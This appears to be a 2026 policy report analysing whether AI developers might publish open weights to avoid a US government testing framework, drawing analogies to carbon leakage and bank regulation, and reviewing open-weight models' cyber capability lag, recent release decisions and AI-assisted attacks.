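Dechezleprêtre and colleagues concluded only that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage. *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, an article in World Commerce Review, argues that the reassuring European studies assume market conditions that the EU's tougher climate targets could change, and that the carbon price has already risen.

The American cases differ from the European one mainly in how easily supply could switch. A customer can't tell whether electricity came from New York or Pennsylvania, and the power lines and gas plants already existed. The Californian companies also had similar plants with spare capacity. A European steelmaker without spare capacity abroad would have needed years to build a new plant, and would have wanted to be confident the difference in carbon prices would last.

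### When the looser rule covers a type of product

American fuel-economy rules let companies take advantage of a looser standard by changing what they sold, without moving any operations. Congress created the rules in 1975, after the oil crisis. Each manufacturer's new vehicles had to average a minimum number of miles per gallon, with separate standards for cars and light trucks. Pickups and vans were then mostly work vehicles for farmers and tradespeople, so a looser standard for them seemed reasonable.

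By the late 1990s the standard was 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks. Over 12,000 miles, a vehicle that just met the car standard would use about 436 gallons of fuel, and one that just met the truck standard would use about 580, a third more. The heaviest pickups and sport utility vehicles had no standard.

The definition of a light truck depended partly on features that manufacturers could change, such as ground clearance and whether removing the rear seats left a flat cargo floor. Minivans and most sport utility vehicles qualified, although many families used them as cars. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback, also counted as a truck. In 2004 Subaru altered its Outback so that even the saloon version would qualify.

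Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new American vehicles in 1975 to about half in the early 2000s. We can't attribute all of this growth to the standards. Fuel was cheap for much of the period, many buyers liked large vehicles, and a 25 per cent tariff on imported trucks made trucks profitable for American manufacturers. The PT Cruiser and the Outback are stronger evidence that the looser rule affected manufacturers' decisions, because neither was an obvious truck. But the extra pollution depends on what people would otherwise have bought. Someone who chose a sport utility vehicle over a small car burned much more fuel, whereas relabelling an Outback as a truck didn't by itself make it burn more. The relabelling still did some harm, because adding a fairly efficient vehicle to the truck fleet raised the fleet's average fuel economy and allowed manufacturers to sell less efficient trucks.

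### Charging for carbon at the border

Two American bank regulators withdrew their lending guidance when lending moved to firms it didn't cover. Border carbon adjustment is a way to respond to leakage while keeping the rule. In its full form, importers pay a charge based on the emissions from making their goods, and exporters get back the carbon costs they paid at home, so foreign and domestic producers face similar carbon costs in both markets.

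In Böhringer and colleagues' comparison, border adjustment reduced the average leakage rate from 12 to 8 per cent. For every 100 tonnes that the coalition cut, global emissions would fall by 92 tonnes instead of 88. The adjustment did more for the coalition industries it protected, whose output fell by 1 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent. Much of the leakage remained, which makes sense because a charge on imported steel doesn't stop other countries from burning the coal and oil that the coalition no longer buys.

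Border adjustment also changed how the cost was split between countries. The coalition lost about three times as much economic output as the rest of the world without it, and about the same amount as the rest of the world with it. Böhringer and colleagues thought this shift might persuade other countries to adopt their own carbon rules, but might also start trade disputes.

The University of Oldenburg, where Böhringer works, notes that a carbon charge on imports set for a whole industry gives foreign firms no direct reason to pollute less. If officials charge every imported tonne of steel as though making it released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a mill that releases only 1 tonne pays the same as one that releases 2.

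The EU's charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, took effect on 1 January 2026 after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at a price linked to the price of EU allowances, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. They can calculate what they owe from a plant's own verified emissions, so they pay less for goods from cleaner plants. For most of these goods, companies that import no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt. The European Commission expected this to exempt about 90 per cent of importers while still covering about 99 per cent of the emissions, because a few large importers bring in nearly all the goods.

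The EU is introducing the charge gradually and will stop giving free allowances to makers of the same goods by 2034. If an allowance costs €75 by then, an importer of a tonne of steel whose production released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide would owe €150, or €110 if the mill had already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home.

The EU's carbon border mechanism doesn't refund exporters' carbon costs, so European companies could lose customers outside the EU as their free allowances disappear. Foreign companies can also send steel from their cleanest mills to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces the charge without reducing emissions. It is too early to measure either effect, because importers can't buy certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027.

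## Would a developer publish weights to avoid testing?

A developer would publish a model's weights to avoid testing only if avoiding the test was worth more to it than exclusive access to the model, because publishing gives away the product it sells. By contrast, a bank that moved loans into a conduit kept nearly all the income and escaped at least 90 per cent of the capital charge.

### The choice at launch

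Suppose a developer has finished a model that the US framework would cover if it stayed closed. The developer can submit the model for testing and then sell access to it, or publish the weights straight away. Publishing pays if:

revenue lost by giving up exclusive access < cost of delay + (chance of a government restriction × cost of the restriction)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would earn $400 million a month for eight months, or $3.2 billion in all, before a newer model replaced it. Testing would delay the launch by a month but not the replacement, so it would cost the developer $400 million. Publishing the weights to avoid testing would then be worthwhile only if it forfeited less than 12.5 per cent of the $3.2 billion. A 10 per cent chance of a restriction costing $2 billion if the model stayed closed would raise the expected cost of not publishing to $600 million,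 and the threshold to 18.75 per cent.

For delay alone, the threshold is the months of delay divided by the months of sales, so it is the same for large and small developers. If new models came out so fast that each sold for only four months, the threshold for a month's delay would rise to 25 per cent.

Real interruptions have lasted about this long. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for weeks while officials reviewed it, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the export controls on Anthropic's models on 13 June, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* dates Fable 5's return to 1 July, about two and a half weeks later. Sacra's market research profile *Anthropic* puts the company's revenue that quarter at $11.6 billion, or about $890 million a week. Two and a half weeks of that is about $2.2 billion, but customers could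 still use Anthropic's older models, so the lost sales were presumably much smaller. A restriction that cost $2 billion would therefore have been severe even for Anthropic at the time. Its revenue has since grown to $17 billion a quarter, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), so a similar interruption would now put about 50% more revenue at risk.

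The example probably overstates the attraction of publishing. If declining the test would cost the developer only $80 million, the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. Publishing also doesn't remove every risk from the government. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department named the company a supply-chain risk. Officials could take the same steps against a company that publishes its weights.

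Publishing weights doesn't always save a month, either. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A careful developer has good reason to test longer before a release it can't undo. The exemption therefore saves the most time for developers that would do the least testing on their own.

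Testing could also slow a developer's research, besides losing it a month of sales. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thought the review might limit staff's use of the new model. Any research on the next model that relies on the new one would then take longer.

### How much revenue publishing forfeits

Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and compete with its developer on price. Sacra notes that Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that the coding company Cursor built one of its models on an earlier Kimi model.

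Anthropic earned 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges and the rest from subscriptions. If publishing its models cost it a quarter of its usage revenue and no subscriptions, it would lose almost 20 per cent of its total revenue, more than the higher threshold in the example. Cutting usage prices by a quarter to match other hosts would reduce revenue by the same amount, unless customers used the models more.

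Some customers would stay with a developer that published its weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets its price and openness knowing that a rival will arrive later. Companies that build products on a model learn its quirks, and much of that knowledge is useless with another model. If they learn enough, the developer can be fairly open and still keep them. But openness in this paper includes documentation and tools as well as weights, and the developer always collects a fee. Customers' knowledge ties them to the model rather than to the developer, so if the weights are public, they can run the same model through a cheaper host.

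Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analysed a rule quite like the American one, in which only closed models bear a regulatory cost. In their model, a developer that would otherwise stay closed opens up only if:

p > θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

The regulatory cost is p, and θ is how open a model must be to escape it, from 0 to 1. The finished product earns α₁, of which a closed developer keeps the share δ. Preparing a release costs α₀, which the paper sets equal to the original model's performance. An open developer gains ε in reputation and, because users run the model themselves, saves c in running costs, both as shares of α₁. Opening the model to avoid regulation is therefore worthwhile only if p exceeds θ times the net cost of opening it, which is the revenue given up plus the expense of the release, minus these two benefits.

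Qiu and colleagues found that developers of strong models tend to keep them closed and absorb the regulatory cost, because a strong model earns plenty without outside improvements. Their formula also implies that, for the same regulatory cost, the US exemption should tempt more developers to publish weights than the EU's stricter definition of an open model would, because they would give up less to qualify. The paper models only one developer and one customer, so it can't show how a developer would respond to rivals that publish.

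### Which developers would change their plans

The table applies the illustrative thresholds to four invented developers.

| Developer | Effect of publishing on its revenue | No testing | One month's delay | Delay and possible restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on paid access | Loses 60% | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Sells access and some consulting | Loses 15% | Closed | Closed | Publishes |
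| Mostly sells consulting | Loses 8% | Closed | Publishes | Publishes |
| Sells chips or cloud services | Gains 5% | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |

Only the two developers in the middle change their plans because of the rule. A chip company can give a model away because people need chips to run it, and a cloud company can charge for hosting it. The exemption leaves these companies' models untested, but it isn't why they publish them. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found a pattern consistent with this before the exemption existed. For-profit organisations were on average 14 to 18 per cent less likely than others to open-source a model, but big technology companies were 20 per cent more likely than other for-profit organisations to do so.

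The developers in the middle are also likely to have weaker models. A company loses little by publishing its weights if free models already do nearly everything its own model does, but such a model may not be "state-of-the-art", so the framework may not cover it anyway. Most of the companies whose models the government most wants to test therefore have the least reason to use the exemption.

Timing also makes switching to open weights less attractive. A developer avoids the testing delay only if it publishes the weights at launch, when exclusive access is most valuable. It would lose much less by publishing after open-weight rivals have caught up, but by then it has already gone through the test.

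Developers could get around this if officials exempt any model whose developer says it will eventually publish the weights. The developer in the example could then skip the test, sell exclusive access for seven months, and publish at the start of the eighth. Even if publishing wiped out all of that month's revenue, the developer would lose only $400 million, the same amount the delay would have cost. If it kept any of that revenue, it would come out ahead, at least by this calculation. So the wording of the exemption, which is unpublished, could matter more than any of the figures.

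A company also has to consider how long the exemption will last, since Mitchell reports that officials might end it. This shouldn't much affect a developer with a single model ready to publish. But rebuilding a whole business around the exemption would be a considerable risk, as the mere prospect of tighter rules stopped conduits growing for three years.

### Publishing a slightly weaker model

A developer can keep its flagship closed and publish the weights of a slightly weaker model. Suppose the framework would cover both models, and the flagship earns $300 million a month and the weaker model $100 million, each for eight months. Publishing the weaker model avoids a month's delay, worth $100 million. If the developer then loses half of that model's $800 million revenue and 5 per cent of the flagship's $2.4 billion, publishing costs it $520 million. The developer might still publish to attract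 users or improve its reputation, but avoiding a test wouldn't be reason enough.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the models they publish weaker than their flagships, since a closer match would take more paying customers. But this gap may do little for safety, because a model can be noticeably worse than the flagship for a paying programmer and still be almost as useful to someone planning an attack. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, nearly matched the company's best closed model on biological knowledge.

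### When customers and investors move

Customers can switch to open-weight models even if no developer changes its plans. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good "without the price tag". He was complaining about price, in early June, two months before the exemption. Testing could lead more customers to switch if they got tired of waiting, or if a restriction cut them off, as happened when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

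Legitimate customers who switch to open-weight models add little risk by doing so. A bank that starts summarising contracts with Qwen doesn't create a new danger, and anyone who wanted to misuse Qwen could already have done so. The risk increases more when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model that it would otherwise have kept closed. Customers matter mainly because their spending on hosting and support can help pay for the next open-weight model.

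Investors could have a similar effect by funding open-weight developers instead of companies that face government restrictions. Fortune suggested the June controls might make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead in November, so the controls didn't deter all investors, but that is little evidence of whether some put more money into open-weight developers.

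### How well the analogies fit

Banks and polluters moved more activity outside a rule when customers could easily replace what it covered, as they could with mortgages and electricity. AI models are less interchangeable. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) cites technology analyst Ben Thompson's point that whether one model can replace another depends on the task. An open-weight model may be fine for routine coding but not for work that needs the best model available. For the developer, however, the closed and open versions can be the same model, which makes them closer substitutes than two steel mills.

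Compliance costs are harder to compare. In the conduit example, avoiding the rule saved a bank 0.72 per cent of the loans' value a year, while a month's testing costs the invented developer 12.5 per cent of a model's revenue. On those figures, the developer has the larger cost to avoid. But publishing weights lets competitors sell the developer's model, whereas a bank with a conduit kept collecting the interest and a manufacturer that moves abroad still sells its steel. This is probably the strongest reason to expect less deliberate avoidance in AI.

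Moving is far easier in AI because a developer can upload weights in a day, much faster than a manufacturer can build a plant or a bank can set up a conduit. Tech Policy Press describes Meta as planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after keeping version 1.1 closed, so a model family can switch from closed to open between versions. Carbon leakage usually happens gradually, as many companies each move a little production. There are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, so one decision to publish could matter more than years of small changes.

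Carbon pricing is a better analogy here than the banks' conduits. Banks suffered most of the conduits' losses because they had guaranteed the debts. Those losses eventually gave them a reason to be careful, and the guarantees gave regulators something to charge capital against. People who download weights don't demand a guarantee from the developer, so regulators have nothing comparable to charge for. A polluter bears almost none of the climate damage it causes, and an open-weight developer is in much the same position if a stranger uses its model in an attack.

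Conduits were also easier to reverse than a release of weights, and their market shrank by over a third within months of the 2007 panic. A mill can close, but the carbon it has emitted stays in the air for a very long time. Published weights resemble that carbon because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them. Transformer reports that people have already put hundreds of versions of gpt-oss online without its safeguards. Unlike the carbon, though, an old model may become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

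The analogies also leave out the benefits of openness. Extra carbon emissions benefit almost nobody, but outside researchers can study published weights, and defenders can use them to find flaws in their own systems. If the Washington Examiner article is right that open and closed models have different "security properties", extending the test to open weights might achieve less than extending a carbon price to another steel mill. This weakens the case for covering open models, but it doesn't make it any safer for a developer to move a closed model into the open category.

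### How much leakage would be too much

Carbon leakage has to exceed 100 per cent before a rule does more harm than good, because a tonne does the same damage everywhere. An untested open-weight model, however, may do more damage than an untested closed model of the same ability, because its developer can't withdraw it and other people can remove its safeguards. If the open release does k times as much harm, the testing regime becomes harmful on balance when:

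leakage rate > 1 ÷ k

The leakage rate here is calculated as if every model were closed, and k converts the result into actual harm. If k is 4, the threshold is 25 per cent.

Suppose ten dangerous closed models would each do one unit of harm if nobody tested them, and testing removes all the harm from those that stay closed. Suppose also that a model does four units of harm if its developer publishes the weights instead. If two developers publish, the total harm is eight units, which is still less than the ten units without testing. If three publish, the harm rises to twelve units.

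Testing won't remove all the harm. If it removes only half, total harm still falls when one developer in ten switches, to 8.5 units (4 from the published model and 4.5 from the other nine). If two switch, it rises to 12. The threshold for the leakage rate is still 25 per cent, but leakage now reaches it when about one developer in seven switches.

Nobody has measured k, and it probably varies a lot between models. If a published model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, publishing it may do almost no extra harm. The first public model that could reliably break into well-defended networks might have a k far above 4. A model that helps defenders more than attackers could have a k below 1.

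If k is 4 and leakage matches the 12 per cent average in the carbon models, testing would still be worthwhile, but there's no reason to expect the same rate in AI. The release choice suggests that few developers of the most capable closed models would publish their weights to avoid a test. If k is very high, though, even one developer doing so could be enough to make testing no longer worthwhile.

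### When a covered company would stop cooperating

With erosion, the company keeps its model closed whether or not it takes part in testing. It keeps taking part as long as the cost of testing, including sales lost to exempt rivals as a result, is lower than the expected cost of refusing.

Suppose that testing costs the company in the example $400 million in delay, and that refusing would raise the chance of a $2 billion restriction from 10 to 35 per cent. Refusing then adds an expected cost of $500 million, so the company cooperates. If an exempt rival launches a comparable model during the review and takes $150 million in sales that the company would have kept by launching on time, taking part costs $550 million and the company would do better to refuse.

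This calculation should include only sales lost because of testing. A company can't win back a customer who left for a cheaper open-weight model by refusing tests, so it may complain about exempt rivals and still have little to gain from refusing. It would have more to gain if open-weight models got so close to the frontier that a month's delay for testing decided which company got a customer.

Companies probably stay in the testing framework mainly because they fear government action. Tech Policy Press calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because of the threat of export controls or other intervention. Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, even though OpenAI had agreed to a delay. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but it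 waited. Companies may also value the expert scrutiny, or want to offer customers a model the government has reviewed.

A company's decision to accept testing may depend more on what other covered companies do than on what exempt ones do, since the other covered companies usually have more closely competing models. If one of them refused testing and faced no consequences, the rest would have less reason to fear doing the same, and they would also face a rival that could launch a month earlier. Cooperation could therefore last a long time and then collapse quickly.

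The evidence is mixed on whether companies accept burdens that their rivals avoid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow frontier development on its own. But on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic chose that delay and could end it at any time, so it might still object to a delay that the government imposed only on closed models.

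Regulators can also give up on oversight. Two American agencies dropped their leveraged lending guidance partly because lending had moved to firms the guidance didn't cover. Officials could likewise decide that testing closed models is pointless if similar open ones are free to download.

Making refusal more costly keeps covered companies in the testing scheme, but it also gives them more reason to publish their weights, because refusing is no longer a cheaper way to avoid a test. The added incentive to publish should be small for a company that relies on paid access. In the example, publishing would cost such a company $1.92 billion (60 per cent of $3.2 billion), while submitting to the test would cost it $400 million.

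## Has risky capability moved into open-weight models so far?

Open-weight models became much better at hacking during 2026, but the improvement began before the exemption and came mostly from Chinese developers that already published their weights. Meta has made the clearest American move towards open release since August, but it gave reasons other than the exemption and has kept its strongest models closed.

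### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI estimated the capability lag by finding closed models that scored about the same as the leading open-weight ones and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Most of that narrowing must have happened before anyone outside the government knew there would be an exemption.

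The July estimate is based on two models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June. On UK AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. Both of those models were about four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on complete attacks. UK AISI gave these results less weight because it has few simulated networks like this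 one, and because a model can stall either when it can't complete one hard step or when it loses track of a long plan.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't look for the settings that would get the most out of them. An attacker with a particular target might put more effort into finding them. The estimate also covers only cyber skills, so we can't use it to judge how far behind these models are at helping someone make a biological weapon.

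CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models CAISI used for comparison. In its full assessment, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills well below those of the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports a similar result from a joint American and British test of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

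The newest cyber estimate comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In mid-October, Epoch found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. The lag also grows until a better open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.2 matched February's closed models when it was released in June, a lag of four months. If no better open-weight model had appeared by September, the lag would have been seven months.

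The estimated lag between open and closed models can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected some such tuning in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which seemed brittle for a model with such high scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the difference between public and private benchmarks supports his suspicion.

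| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

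If the exemption had led developers to publish their best closed models, the lag should have fallen sharply after August. Epoch's October figure shows no sign of that. This is a weak test, though, because a company could publish a model well below the frontier without changing the lag.

### What a lag in months leaves out

A six-month lag can mean a small or very large difference in ability, depending on how much the leading models improved in that time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. A lag of six or seven months in mid-October puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of March or April, so it probably hadn't quite matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, though it may have just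 done so.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures this more directly, by the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. Among models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so on this trend it could handle tasks about half as long. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 managed tasks of a little over three hours, so a model 5.7 months behind them would manage tasks of about an hour and a half.

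More computing power can make up for some of this lag. When the testers let GPT-5.3-Codex use more of it on the tasks it had failed, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. We don't know whether an open-weight model would gain as much, but if it did, a patient attacker could make up the whole estimated lag by using more computing power.

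The best closed models have meanwhile kept improving. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations on 1 December to reassess their cyber risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built, even though the testers hadn't planted a flaw in it. If both models are closed, as seems likely, the lag before an open-weight model can do the same has only just begun.

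Lags measured from release dates also exclude the time a developer has a model before selling it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners at first, and a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind the best models that exist than behind the best models on sale. Defenders benefit from the extra time only if they get access to the stronger models during it.

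### Release decisions before and after 4 August

Most developers have continued to release models as they did before the exemption. The table compares each release decision with the company's earlier practice, because another open release from a company that always publishes its weights isn't evidence of a shift.

| Date | Developer | Decision | Compared with earlier practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Published Gemma 3 and kept its stronger Gemini models closed | Same |
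| August 2025 | OpenAI | Published gpt-oss and kept its best models closed | More open |
| August 2025 | xAI | Published Grok 2.5, a model from 2024 | Same |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Kept Qwen3-Max closed | Same |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Published Nemotron 3 Nano | Same |
| About April 2026 | DeepSeek | Published V4-Pro | Same |
| June 2026 | Zhipu | Published GLM-5.2 | Same |
| Late July 2026 | Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence | Same, apart from the licence |
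| **4 August 2026** | **White House** | **Showed companies the framework** | |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta | Published Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | More open |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Kept GPT-6 Astra closed | Same |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta | Launched Muse Wonder as a closed model | Same as earlier Muse models |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Published Muse Spark 1.2 | More open |
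| By mid-October 2026 | Zhipu | Published GLM-5.3 | Same |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot | Published Kimi K3.1 Pro | Same, with less training in hacking |
| Mid-November 2026 | Alibaba | Kept Qwen4-Max closed | Same as Qwen3-Max |

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, which Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), is the hardest to classify. In July the investor Tomasz Tunguz had listed Qwen 3.8, a very large model that Alibaba had just previewed, among upcoming open releases. Compared with Qwen 3.8, Qwen4-Max looks like a move towards closed models, but Alibaba had kept the previous Max model closed too. The American exemption can't explain the decision either way, since it gives a developer a reason to publish its model's weights.

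Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights at the end of the month. It did so on schedule, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The summer's largest open release was therefore under way before the White House showed anyone its framework.

Some future releases would also tell us little. Nvidia was publishing weights long before August, and xAI has published old models after replacing them.

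### Meta's return to open weights

Meta's releases look most like the shift that critics of the exemption predicted. The company built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, which it began releasing in February 2023, but it kept its first Muse models closed. On 10 August, six days after the White House meeting, it published Muse Glimmer, a set of small models that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time.

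PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta released the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. By then the model was no longer Meta's best, since the company had launched Muse Wonder three days earlier and acknowledged that Muse Spark Open was less capable, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

Six days is far too short to train a family of models, so Meta must have begun work on Glimmer before the meeting. It had signed the July letter defending open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made the same case in the Wall Street Journal that month. Its return to open weights fits the policy it was already arguing for, though Meta might also have heard about the exemption early or guessed that it was coming.

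The order of the releases is probably better evidence. Publishing weights avoids the testing delay only if it happens at launch, and Meta had been selling access to Muse Spark 1.2 for at least two months when it published the weights. If Meta wanted to avoid a test, it would have had most reason to publish Muse Wonder, but it kept that model closed. However, if officials exempt models on a promise of later publication, Muse Spark 1.2 could have escaped review while Meta was still selling exclusive access.

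Meta gave political and commercial reasons for releasing open weights. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to a few institutions controlling advanced AI. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) describes policy recommendations for keeping the United States ahead of China. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives the business explanation that AI had become expensive to run and companies wanted control of their models. Nolan adds that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that a commitment to openness would set Meta apart.

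None of these reasons was avoiding a government review, and neither were any of those Moonshot gave for its October model. Zuckerberg came closest when he called for "removing the hurdles" facing American open-source models, but the hurdles in these reports were limits on training data and on distillation, not testing. A company's silence is weak evidence in any case, because a company that published a model to avoid a test would be unwise to say so while officials were considering whether to end the exemption.

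Even if the exemption had no effect on Meta's decision, Muse Spark Open is an example of the coverage gap. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because of its open weights and checked it against its own framework for severe risks. The announcement mentions no outside evaluator. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so people can use and retrain it without Meta seeing what they do.

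The release may not have added much to what attackers could already download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can trail on a general index and still be better at hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

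Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful for cyberattacks before publishing it. The company announced the model in late October. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from the text the model learned from and the practice tasks used in later training. It kept the material that taught general coding.

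To measure the effect of these precautions, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without them. It tested how well each could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent and the filtered one 81.0 per cent.

That is a fairly modest reduction. The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still passed about four fifths. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the previous model's score as 33 per cent. The score therefore rose by 48 points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, which removed about a sixth of the gain.

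General coding skill probably explains much of the capability that remained. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same abilities as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted the model to stay useful to programmers. It seems to have succeeded, given the model's place on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer willing to accept a weaker coding model could presumably remove more.

Moonshot hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't run it on other models or see how hard its tasks are. An 81 per cent score could mean that the model can break into well-defended systems or that most of the tasks were easy. The nine-point difference is more useful because it compares two versions on the same test, but it may understate or overstate the effect on real attacks. For example, if the filtering mainly removed the ability to complete the hardest tasks, it could hinder real attacks more than it lowers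 the average score.

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, this promise is weak, because Moonshot could keep it while publishing a model as good at hacking as the best closed model, without that model's monitoring or account bans. If the frontier means only open-weight models, the promise is much stricter, and a developer whose models keep improving would have trouble keeping it for long.

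Removing hacking data from the training set should protect for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because the model never learns some of the material and a prompt can't recover it. Someone with the weights could still train the model on other hacking data. That takes more skill and money than getting past a refusal, but once one person does it and uploads the result, others can download it.

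Moonshot took these steps although the American framework didn't cover it, so a developer can have its own reasons to limit a dangerous ability. The Chinese government may have influenced the decision. A week before the announcement, the government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. But Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before that proposal appeared, so the proposal can't be the whole explanation unless the company knew about it in advance.

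### What attackers are using

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using what its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, calls agentic offensive frameworks, software in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Its developers originally meant it for testing an organisation's defences. The agency said attacks had become cheaper because people were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

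Artex was attracting the most attention of these frameworks. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but the NCSC found no attacks that exploited new kinds of weakness. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

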